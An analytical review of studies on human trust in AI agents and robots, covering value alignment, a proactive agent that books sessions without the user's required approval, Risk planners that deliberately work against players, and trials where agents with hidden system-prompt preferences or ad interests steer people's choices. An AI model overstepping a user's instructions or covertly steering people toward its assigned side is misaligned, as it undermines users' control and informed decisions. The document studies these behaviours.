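Thirty University of Michigan students took part in one experiment and 24 in another. Each completed three 40-site missions, one with each version of the robot, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which version they had. They moved a trust slider after every site and answered Muir's nine-item questionnaire after every mission.

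The experiments differed in the robot's initial beliefs about people. In Experiment 1, it began with an informed prior, a distribution of health weights that Bhat and colleagues estimated from earlier participants in the same task. This distribution leaned towards saving health. In Experiment 2, the robot began with an uninformed prior, in which every weight was equally likely.

The comparison also depends on the fixed weights of the two non-adapting versions, which Bhat and colleagues do not state for either experiment. They attribute the results of Experiment 1 to a robot whose priorities were already close to its users', which implies that its fixed weights came from the informed prior. For Experiment 2, the best evidence is their earlier study of 12 engineering students, which used the same set-up and took the fixed weights from the uniform distribution. The average of that distribution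 is 0.5, the value in the simulation, so the non-adapting robots in Experiment 2 probably gave health and time equal weight, while most participants cared more about health.

| | Exp. 1: non-learner | Exp. 1: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 1: adaptive learner | Exp. 2: non-learner | Exp. 2: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 2: adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
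| Trust after last site (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Muir's questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreements (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In Experiment 1, trust did not differ significantly between the three robots. Bhat and colleagues rightly conclude that personalised alignment brings no benefit when the robot starts with a good estimate of people's values. But all three robots already had roughly the right priorities, so the experiment hardly tested how a mismatch between the robot's priorities and the human's affects trust.

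Participants intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, and this was the only significant difference. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. The result could also be due to chance, since they tested seven measures, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

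In Experiment 2, people trusted the adaptive learner much more than either of the others, on both the slider and the questionnaire. The non-adaptive learner, which worked out what people wanted but didn't act on it, did little better than the non-learner. The earlier study of 12 students also found the highest trust in the adaptive learner, but it may not be independent confirmation. Data collection was still under way, and the same students could be among the 24.

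Trust in the non-learner was 0.33 at the end of the mission, below its average of 0.42, so people were losing trust during the mission. In Experiment 1, trust in the same version ended above its average. Comparing the non-learner across the two experiments gives perhaps the most direct estimate of how much the mismatch lowered trust. Average trust was 0.73 when the robot's fixed weights were close to people's own and 0.42 when they were not, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. Bhat and colleagues did not assign people to the experiments at random, though both groups came from the same university.

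### The robot that came to agree with people

Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues calculated it from the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated before the mission. This is sensible when goals differ because it scores the team by the participant's standard instead of the robot's. By that standard, bad advice did little measurable harm, though a sample of 24 could easily miss a moderate difference.

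*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, which reports on the same 24 students, offers an explanation. The drone's reading usually gave them enough information to decide alone. Their choices were very similar whichever robot advised them, and only the adaptive learner matched those choices.

If people's choices hardly changed, agreements rose from 28.2 to 35.6 mainly because the robot was following them, not because they followed the adaptive learner more. The agreement count then measures how well the robot had learned and is weak evidence of reliance.

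It also casts doubt on the choice rule. If someone with a trust of 0.65 accepted advice outright at 65% of sites, a robot with different advice should have produced noticeably different choices. The students seem to have used the slider to rate the robot's judgement while relying mostly on their own. A switch rate would have shown how often they changed their choices to follow the robot, but measuring it would have required participants to record a choice before seeing the recommendation.

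The ratings are still informative. People gave low ratings to a robot whose priorities didn't suit them, and since they could manage without it, their distrust did them little harm. They also reported less frustration with the adaptive learner and felt they performed better with it.

The method treats each person's weights as fixed. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a plain-language account of the study, notes that someone with very little time left may start taking more risks. A robot that had correctly learned that person's caution would then no longer match their priorities. Bhat's *Publications* page lists a 2025 follow-up in which the weights depend on the situation. The follow-up uses an online survey to estimate the weights and a simulation to compare robots that do and don't account for this dependence.

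### Telling a mismatch from a mistake

The trust model's main weakness is that it treats all failures alike. Suppose the robot recommends going in and the soldier is shot. The robot may have misread the site, or it may have read the site correctly but given injury less weight than the soldier does. The advice may also have been sound whatever one's priorities, and the soldier was unlucky. β rises by the same amount in each case, so the model cannot distinguish a robot that has different priorities from one that is bad at its job. A trust slider has the same limitation because it combines both problems in one number.

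Researchers could separate the two by varying the robot's ability and goals independently. In the search task, they would first estimate each participant's weights from choices made without advice. Half the participants would then get a robot with those weights, and half would get a robot with bolder ones. Within each half, some robots would have an accurate scanner and others a faulty one. The numbers below are invented. A recommendation is "bad" if it is worse by the participant's own weights, given what an accurate scanner would show.

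| | Shared goals: participant's own weights | Differing goals: bolder weights |
|---|---|---|
| Able: accurate scanner | No bad recommendations | 10 bad recommendations, all too bold |
| Unable: faulty scanner | 10 bad recommendations, 5 too bold and 5 too cautious | More than 10 bad recommendations, mostly too bold |

The most useful comparison is between the able robot with bolder weights and the unable robot with shared weights. Both give ten bad recommendations, so the trust model predicts equal trust in them if participants judge both by the same standard. Any consistent difference would show that people respond to the reason for bad advice as well as the amount. To remove the effect of luck, the researchers could show everyone the accurate reading after each site. They would have to hide it until then, or participants could ignore the robot, as the Michigan students apparently did.

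Participants should respond differently to the two robots even if they trust them equally overall. If the able but bold robot recommends waiting, the danger must be well above a cautious participant's threshold, so the participant should follow the advice readily and be suspicious only when the robot recommends going in. If the robot has a faulty scanner, the participant should have some doubt about both recommendations. Researchers should therefore calculate compliance separately for each recommendation. In signal detection terms, bolder weights shift the robot's threshold, while a faulty scanner lowers its d-prime, the measure of how well it distinguishes danger from safety.

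The experiment could end by announcing that an engineer has repaired the robot's scanner. This should restore trust only among participants who blamed the robot's ability rather than its priorities. Separate questionnaire items on skill and motives would show whether people can also say which problem they saw. Xie and colleagues' experiment, in which drones varied in both skill and risk tolerance, comes close to this design, but matching the number of bad recommendations would make the comparison cleaner.

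### Correct results that the user did not approve

An experiment can isolate a difference in priorities by keeping all of the agent's results correct. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study assistants that start work before anyone asks. The study asked 30 students and professionals to read week-long logs of such an agent at work.

In one log, a user taking a language class lets an agent book short review sessions but tells it to always ask for confirmation first. On Day 2 the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On Day 4 it adds a session and a reminder to the calendar before telling the user. The booking is correct and doesn't clash with anything, but the agent has done more on its own than the user wanted.

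Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale at Days 2, 4 and 7. In the sequence where the agent respected the user's preference, then ignored it, then respected it again, trust was 4.43 at first and 3.43 at the end, although participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 for appropriateness. Across the sequences, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent began to overstep and rose by 1.27 when it stopped.

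Trust may recover only partly because participants are drawing a reasonable inference, not holding a grudge. A violation shows that the agent is capable of ignoring instructions, and one good day afterwards is weak evidence that it has changed, because an agent that sometimes ignores instructions will also follow them on many days. One participant explained, "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

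These ratings suggest that a reward function based only on results is incomplete. If the user's reward covered just study time and scheduling conflicts, Bhat and colleagues' rule would count the unapproved booking as a success and raise its estimate of trust. To predict the fall in trust, the model would need a term for whether the agent asked the user first. Deciding which aims belong in the reward function is part of measuring a mismatch, and a researcher who omits an aim will see trust fall for no apparent reason.

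The participants read about an agent that worked for someone else and then judged it. Their own calendars were not at stake and they made no choices about the agent, so the study did not measure reliance or intervention. The agent also broke an explicit instruction, which is a matter of integrity as well as priorities. People might be more forgiving of an agent that had to guess how much freedom they would allow it.

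Oh and colleagues propose a behavioural measure that would suit real users: how much a person lets the agent do without approval. If a developer who has let an agent edit test code freely starts reviewing those edits after several errors, they may trust it less. The measure is a form of delegation, and its advantage is that it records trust separately for each kind of task.

They also had language models rate users' trust in simulated conversations with 23 combinations of model and agent software. These ratings correlated at 0.70 with how capably the agent did the work, but capability correlated at only 0.34 with how often the agent stayed within the user's preferred limits. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable but matched users' preferences only 52.4% of the time. Researchers who replace human raters with a language model may therefore miss the kind of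 mismatch that lowered people's trust.

### An agent that ignores the plan and one that opposes it

*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger mismatch in the board game Risk, in which players place armies on a map and try to conquer it. The 18 participants described a strategy in ordinary language, and an AI planner turned it into moves. The planner had three modes: aligned, which followed the player's strategy; agnostic, which tried only to win; and adversarial, which deliberately worked against the player's intent.

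Players trusted the aligned planner much more than the agnostic one (d = 1.76) or the adversarial one (d = 1.51). Trust in the agnostic and adversarial planners did not differ significantly, though it was slightly higher for the adversarial one. Players also did not rate the adversarial planner as significantly less aligned with their strategy than the agnostic one.

The agnostic planner wanted to win, as the player did, and differed only about the means. On a strict definition their goals matched, but players trusted it no more than a planner that openly opposed them. Players may have judged both planners by whether they did as asked. They may also have been unable to tell a planner with its own idea of how to win from one that was sabotaging them, since both put armies in the wrong places.

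With 18 people, the lack of a difference is not good evidence that the two modes are equivalent. Alrashedy and colleagues also analysed the 54 sets of ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant had supplied three. This discards the main advantage of testing everyone in every mode, which is that each player's ratings can be compared across modes.

Players could accept a plan or send it back with feedback, but the study does not report how often they sent plans back. That share would be a behavioural measure of whether players resisted the adversarial planner more than the agnostic one, even if they rated the two alike.

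### Similar values and displays of integrity

Reward weights describe priorities within one task, but other researchers have studied values in a broader sense. For *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021), Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman had 89 participants team up with five different agents. Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values they rated as closer to their own.

The result fits Bhat and colleagues' second experiment, but the link between two ratings from the same person is weaker evidence than an effect of the robot's actual weights. Perceived similarity could result from trust as well as cause it, because someone who has come to trust an agent for other reasons may assume that it shares their values.

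An agent can also talk about its principles without changing what it does. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in food from pictures, with help from an AI agent. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation: a baseline, or one that emphasised honesty about the agent's confidence, transparency about how it reached its answer, or fairness, meaning openness about possible biases in its data and methods. The agent was wrong in four of the 15 rounds.

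In each round, participants indicated whether they trusted themselves or the agent more for that dish, and then chose whose answer to use. Mehrotra and colleagues called trust appropriate when a person trusted and chose the better performer, and inconsistent when a person chose the party they trusted less. An inconsistent choice could still turn out well if that party was the better performer.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Inconsistent choices | Better performer chosen |
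|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 40.5% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 35.3% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 37.0% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 27.8% | 77.0% |

The last column adds together appropriate trust and the inconsistent choices that turned out well.

The honesty explanations produced the highest trust ratings, about 8 points above the baseline on the trust meter in the researchers' statistical model, but did not make trust significantly more appropriate. The fairness explanations made trust significantly more appropriate without significantly raising the ratings. Which explanation researchers would recommend therefore depends on whether they measure the level of trust or its appropriateness.

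Fairness raised appropriate trust by 13 percentage points over the baseline, but people chose the better performer only 2.5 points more often. Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from people whose stated trust now matched a good choice they might have made anyway.

The experiment provides less evidence about integrity than its title suggests. The agent's explanations expressed principles, but it had no conflicting interest to test them, and Mehrotra and colleagues defined its trustworthiness as how well it estimated calories. A dishonest agent could give the same explanations. Participants responded mainly to accuracy. Their trust fell by about 15 points after a wrong answer that followed a right one, and by about 35 after two wrong answers in a row.

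The inconsistent choices matter most for inferring trust from behaviour. Depending on the explanation, people went against their own stated trust in 28% to 41% of rounds, and they were often right to do so. In the baseline group, people picked the better performer in 81% of the choices that contradicted their stated trust, compared with 71% of those that matched it. The question about trust did not capture whatever guided the contradictory choices.

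## Trials where the agent has an undisclosed preference or interest

Players in the Risk experiment had described the strategy they wanted, so they could check the planner's moves against it. When an agent has an undisclosed preference, people have nothing comparable to check its advice against, and the advice may be sound. The farming trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues measured how far such an agent can sway experts when neither option is a mistake.

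### The task and the hidden instructions

The fictional cooperative ran a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or close it. To be worth keeping, the service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then submitted an estimate and a recommendation. Turner lists the five decisions they faced:

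| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in productivity on farms that joined with the change on farms that didn't. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for other differences between them. Each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Two competent analysts could therefore honestly make opposite recommendations from the same data.

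The agent's side on each decision came from its system prompt, a set of instructions that participants could not see. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, explains that the prompt also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

All participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Almost a third had at most two years' professional experience of analysis, so some press coverage exaggerated in calling the participants top experts. They were also new to farming.

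### What the coin flip isolates

An ordinary agreement rate would be hard to interpret here, since an analyst and an agent may have picked up the same habits from the same textbooks. A coin flip rules out shared habits, because nothing about the analyst can affect which side the agent takes. Researchers can then compare the analysts whose agent favoured option A with those whose agent favoured option B:

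effect of the agent's preference = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

Suppose 90% of analysts would choose A whatever the agent said. The share is then 90% in both groups and the effect is zero. These analysts side with the agent 90% of the time when it favours A and 10% of the time when it favours B, which averages out at 50%. The baseline is therefore 50% even when one option is far more popular than the other. With groups of equal size:

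agreement rate = 50% + effect / 2

Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated an effect of 72 percentage points on the analytical decisions, which corresponds to their agreement rate of 86%.

The 86% of decisions that matched what the agent favoured include some that the agent did not change. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent favoured, the coin flip determined 72% of decisions. In the other 28%, people would have made the same choice either way, and that choice matched what the agent favoured half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points. Where the coin flip did determine the decision, the result would still have matched the analyst's unaided choice about half the time. On these assumptions, about 36% of all decisions differed from what the analyst would have chosen alone.

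### Analytical decisions and the final recommendation

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four quantities to estimate:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

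They registered this plan only after 17 participants had started, which weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. Neither the late registration nor the small sample matters much for an effect of 72 points. Fifty people made four analytical decisions each, 200 in total, and one person's decisions are not independent. But even if each person's four decisions carried only as much information as one, the 95% interval around 86% would run from about 76% to 96%.

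The switching result is less certain. When participants had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they changed sides 60% of the time, so they must have done so about 7% of the time when it agreed. On 77% of decisions, however, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. If the switching estimate covers only positions taken before hearing from the agent, it comes from at most 46 decisions, and the agent would have opposed the participant on about half of those.

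The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points if the test was two-sided, and a wider one if it was one-sided. The trial is therefore compatible with either no direct influence on the recommendation or a large influence.

The agent can also influence the recommendation indirectly. If its arguments about outcome and method move an analyst's estimate from 2% to 6%, the estimate crosses the board's threshold for expansion without the agent having to argue for expansion at all. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

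This is plausible, since the researchers designed the task so that the analytical choices would matter, but the figure is imprecise. There were at most 50 recommendations to predict, so the improvement over guessing comes from about ten people. Four two-way preferences also make 16 combinations, with about three people in each. If the researchers fitted their prediction rule to the same recommendations it predicts, some of its accuracy will be due to luck.

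Outside the trial, no one randomly assigns the agent a preference. When the researchers ran it without an assigned preference, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who use the same agent may therefore reach the same answer because the agent tends to favour it, and a reader who compares their reports could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of this false consensus, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

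### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned in advance. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

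Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That is probably right, but the 15% figure is weaker support than it looks. The researchers asked analysts for their reasons, and a good reason to use difference-in-differences is statistical, even if the analyst heard it from the agent. An analyst who gives that reason without mentioning the agent is not denying that the agent had an influence.

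The ownership ratings are not clearly wrong either. The agent's direct effect on the recommendation was uncertain, and participants may have drawn their own conclusion from an estimate that the agent had shaped. A participant could then truthfully say "the recommendation was mine" and still have overlooked the agent's influence on the estimate.

Researchers could ask more directly whether the analyst would have made the same choice without the agent. They couldn't show that any single answer was false, because the agent may have favoured the option the analyst already preferred, but they could test the group's answers together. If everyone said they would have chosen the same option alone, researchers could use the coin flip to show that they were wrong on about 36% of decisions, under the assumptions above.

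Experts sometimes deny having been influenced when asked directly. In an older experiment without AI, described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, but most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

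### Why the analysts followed the agent

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Participants may have followed the agent because they trusted it. If so, those who trusted AI less should have followed it less often, but IT之家 reports that neither trust in AI nor experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably made a difference. This null result does not rule out trust as an explanation, because participants sided with the agent on an average of 3.4 of four decisions, which left little room for differences between people. The sample was also small, and with 50 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

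Participants also had some reason to trust the agent's work. Eleven further analysts completed the task without AI. Six of their 11 analyses (55%) contained serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%), and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and, according to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI. Deferring to the agent on code still looks sensible, but its skill at running a regression is no reason to let it decide whether large farms should count for more than small ones. This is a problem of what Lee and See call specificity.

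Persuasion is just as plausible. The agent gave honest arguments for its side but seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. KIberblick quotes the researchers' view that its influence lay in "making the case for only one option". An analyst who hears three good reasons for one method and none for its rival may reasonably adopt it. The repeated talking points fit this explanation, but they would also fit an analyst who went along for convenience and later had to fill in the box.

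Some participants may not have cared which option they used. Both were defensible, and on 39% of decisions people neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Complete indifference doesn't explain why people gave up positions they had already stated, although they may have held those positions loosely. Indifference would also have been a mistake, because the choices could decide the recommendation.

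Saving effort is harder to rule out as an explanation, because an analyst who objects has to explain why, wait for new code and check it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's work.

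Expertise thus seems to have helped in Iqbal's study but not in the farming trial. One likely reason is that the hiring test contained errors that an expert could find. Reviewing the farming agent's code would have revealed nothing wrong, since the agent expressed its preferences through choices that any reviewer would accept.

Changing one feature of the trial at a time would help to separate these explanations:

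| Change to the trial | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The agent states its preference but gives no arguments | If arguments persuaded people, they follow much less often |
| The same arguments appear in an unsigned briefing note, with no agent | If people were deferring to the agent, the note has much less influence |
| Working code for both options is ready before the decision | If people were saving effort, they follow less often |
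| Participants rate both options before the agent speaks | If people were indifferent, mainly those who rated the options about equal follow |

Researchers could combine the changes to arguments and source by giving some participants a bare preference from the agent, some anonymous arguments, some both, as in the original trial, and some neither. A large effect of the bare preference would be the best evidence of trust, provided that code for both options was ready. Otherwise, people might follow the preference because it was the quickest way to finish.

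One drawback of asking for ratings before the agent speaks is that people form an opinion they might not otherwise have had. Much of the agent's influence may come from speaking first. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned in a discussion pulls later estimates towards it. A separate group that gave no ratings would show how much difference asking for them had made.

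Another useful test would be to have participants advise a different cooperative a week later, without the agent. Those the agent had persuaded should still favour its methods, while those who had followed it to save effort would have no reason to.

### Opinionated writing assistants

An earlier experiment did include a measure taken after the assistant had finished its work. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some writers an AI assistant configured to argue that it is, and others one configured to argue that it is not. The writers then completed a survey of their own attitudes, and another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts.

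The assistant shifted both the writers' posts and the attitudes they reported in the survey. If writers had accepted its suggestions only to save typing, their posts would have changed but their survey answers should not have, since the assistant made no suggestions during the survey. Writers may still have accepted suggestions to save typing and then come to agree with them, because people sometimes come to believe what they have written.

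As in the farming trial, the question had no correct answer and the researchers chose which side the assistant took. The study surveyed participants right after the task, so it cannot show whether their new opinions lasted, and it measured their opinions about social media rather than their trust in the assistant.

### Agents told to steer people towards a worse option

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, one option was best for the participant, but the agent's hidden goal was to promote another. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the version published in September 2026, the instructions gave the agent 100 points if the participant ended up favouring the hidden target, 50 for either of the other poor options and 0 for the best one. This is far more hostile than a difference in reward weights, because the agent earned nothing when the participant favoured the best option.

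The 233 participants each supplied three observations. They talked for at least ten turns to an agent that had a profile of their personality. The behavioural outcome was the change in their ratings of the four options. Compared with the neutral agent, the two agents with hidden goals multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the probability rises by a smaller factor. If 10% of people would otherwise prefer a poor option, multiplying the odds by five raises that to 36%, and by eight to 47%. The largest observed shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

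Some of this gap comes from the neutral agent helping people, who were more likely to recognise the best option after consulting it. A comparison group that received no advice would show how much harm the hidden goals did.

Researchers asked about helpfulness, which is close to trust but not the same:

| Share who called the agent helpful | Neutral agent | The two agents with hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
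| Financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional decisions | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

Participants gave lower ratings, especially for financial decisions, where ratings fell by 11 and 19 points. A few also mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. But a survey that found 79% of users satisfied would not cause concern, and without a neutral agent for comparison, it would give no sign that the advice was working against them.

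In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, adding established manipulation tactics to the agent's instructions did not reliably increase its influence. Telling a capable language model what to aim for seems to have been enough. This fits the farming trial, in which honest argument for one side was very effective. However, Sabour and colleagues' participants were choosing in hypothetical scenarios and had little reason to defend their first answers.

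### Advertising in chatbot answers

An advertiser's interest conflicts only partly with the customer's, because a sponsored product can suit the customer. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot included personalised advertising in its answers, with or without a notice saying so.

Participants found answers with undisclosed advertising more credible and more helpful than the answers of a chatbot without any, although the chatbot's hidden interest was a reason to be more wary. Perhaps naming a product makes an answer seem more specific. When a notice disclosed the advertising, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

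Very few people who received the notice clicked on it, and 49.15% did not notice any advertising. If only those who noticed the advertising trusted the chatbot less, their trust must have fallen about twice as much as the group's average. Before comparing ratings, researchers who study disclosure should therefore ask participants what they saw.

The Commonplace (2026), a research newsletter, reports on two large preregistered trials that measured people's decisions. Decisions show whether people took the advice, which other behavioural measures, such as noticing an advert or clicking on a label, do not. In a shopping experiment, a conversational AI system tripled the number of sponsored choices. The trials also found increases in petition-signing and donations. Simple labels did not cancel the effects, and participants' attitudes did not predict what they did. The tripling is hard to judge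 without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 5% to 15% or from 25% to 75%.

Together, *Ads that Talk Back* and the shopping result suggest that a label can lower trust ratings while much of the influence on choices remains. The two findings come from different people using different systems, so a proper test would measure both trust ratings and choices in one experiment.

### Deception and debriefing

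Participants in all these experiments were unaware of the agent's preference or interest, which would have mattered to them. The researchers could hardly have told them, because *Ads that Talk Back* shows that disclosure changes the rating. If researchers disclose the agent's preference, they measure trust in an agent with a known preference, which is worth knowing but answers a different question.

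A general warning is a possible compromise. Xie and colleagues told participants that the drone might not share their goals, without saying how. In a trial like the farming one, researchers could warn everyone that the agent may favour one option and still flip a coin to decide which option it favours. The comparison between the two groups would remain valid, but it would apply only to people who had been warned, who probably follow the agent less. Researchers could measure how much less by giving the warning to a random half of participants.

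Researchers who conceal the agent's preference can debrief participants after the session, explaining the deception and the reason for it. Participants can usually then withdraw their data. Before the explanation, researchers should check for suspicion with open questions, such as what the study seemed to be about, because asking directly whether the agent seemed biased would suggest the answer. Participants who guessed the deception were in effect taking part in a different experiment, so it is useful to report the results with and without them.

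Participants could also rate their trust just before and just after the debriefing. The difference would show how much of the first rating had depended on assuming that the agent had no preference of its own. The second rating would need careful interpretation, because it may partly reflect anger at the researchers. In *Ads that Talk Back*, participants who learned about the advertising called the practice deceptive, manipulative and predatory.

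Explaining the deception afterwards doesn't always undo its effects. Someone whose opinion of social media has shifted may keep the new opinion even after learning where it came from, and someone who has been deceived once may expect a trick in the next study. Researchers therefore choose tasks in which bad advice does no real damage. The farming cooperative was fictional and both options were defensible. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions because their agent recommended a worse option.

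Trust in Lee and See's sense requires some vulnerability, so tasks in which participants risk nothing measure it less well. A person choosing an imaginary fitness tracker loses nothing by following poor advice, and may follow it more readily than if they were spending their own money. Researchers could add a modest real stake by offering a bonus for choosing the best product, and then pay everyone the full bonus after the debriefing.

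## Economic games where the AI has its own payoff

Economic games pay participants according to their choices, and participants know from the rules what their partner can gain. To measure trust, researchers mostly use the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. Suppose a person with 10 units sends 6 to a partner. The experimenter triples this to 18, and the partner decides how much to return. If the partner returns 9, the person ends with 4 + 9 = 13 units and the partner with 9.

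The amount sent, here 6, is the behavioural measure of trust. The partner loses every unit it returns, so the rules create a conflict of interest that both players know about. Most people send something and most partners return something, although game theory predicts that a selfish partner will return nothing and that the person, expecting this, will send nothing.

### When the partner is a machine

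A researcher who replaces the human partner with a machine must decide who, if anyone, receives the machine's earnings, since the machine has no use for money.

Researchers also have to decide how the machine returns money. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* used an algorithm that cooperated 75% of the time in one session and 25% in another. Other researchers have the machine repeat recorded human choices or let a language model decide, in which case the model's instructions matter. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and a language model cooperated at high rates when the prompt told the model to care about fairness, rather than cooperation or its own interest.

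In a single-round game, the person decides how much to send before the machine acts. Their decision therefore depends on what the researchers have told them and what they assume, not on the machine's actual policy, although that policy does affect what they earn.

### Similar amounts, different emotions

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, gave 229 people, mostly students, $10 each and assigned them one of three kinds of partner. Some played with another participant. Others played with a "robot", a program that chose its return at random from the returns people had made after receiving the same amount. A third group played with the same robot, but a passive participant kept whatever it did not return. The researchers explained to everyone how the robot worked.

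People sent an average of $6.01 to humans, $6.11 to the robot alone and $6.18 to the robot with a human beneficiary. The groups were small, so a true difference of up to about a dollar is possible. More people sent either nothing or everything to a human partner (45%) than to the robot alone (31%) or the robot with a beneficiary (about a quarter). Neither the share sending nothing nor the share sending everything differed significantly on its own, so this is only a hint that people treated the partners differently.

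Participants then rated their emotions. Those who had sent less felt guiltier if a human stood to gain, but not if the robot played alone. People were also angrier about a poor return when a human had chosen the amount. These ratings measure emotions rather than trust, so they don't contradict the amounts sent, but they suggest that people can send the same $6 for different reasons.

### Expecting cooperation without returning it

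In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) recorded people's choices and asked what they expected from their partner. Across nine experiments, 1,975 online workers in the United States each played one game with a human or an AI agent. The AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game, and in the main experiments the researchers told participants it was "being developed" to respond to outcomes much as humans do.

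In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the other games, both players choose at the same time. Defecting always earns more points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, it earns more only against a cooperator, and in Stag Hunt, only against a defector.

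| Game and role | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any game. In the trust game, only the first player's choice measures trust, and first players trusted the AI about as much as they trusted humans. Second players were much less willing to reward an AI than a human for cooperating, but they already knew that their partner had cooperated, so their choice did not require trust. A researcher who saw only the lower cooperation with AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma could easily have mistaken it for distrust.

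Karpus and colleagues call the pattern algorithm exploitation. They found it again in a longer game in which the partner took a risk purely to be kind. 43% of people returned the favour when the partner was human, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who took advantage of the AI also felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a human.

In the main experiments the AI's points went to nobody, so "exploitation" is a strong word for what participants did. In later experiments, the researchers told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still took advantage of it in the trust game. The institution was unnamed, however, and Karpus and colleagues accept that people might feel differently about harming a particular person. The pattern may also depend on culture. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*,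 600 participants in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans.

### Language models as partners

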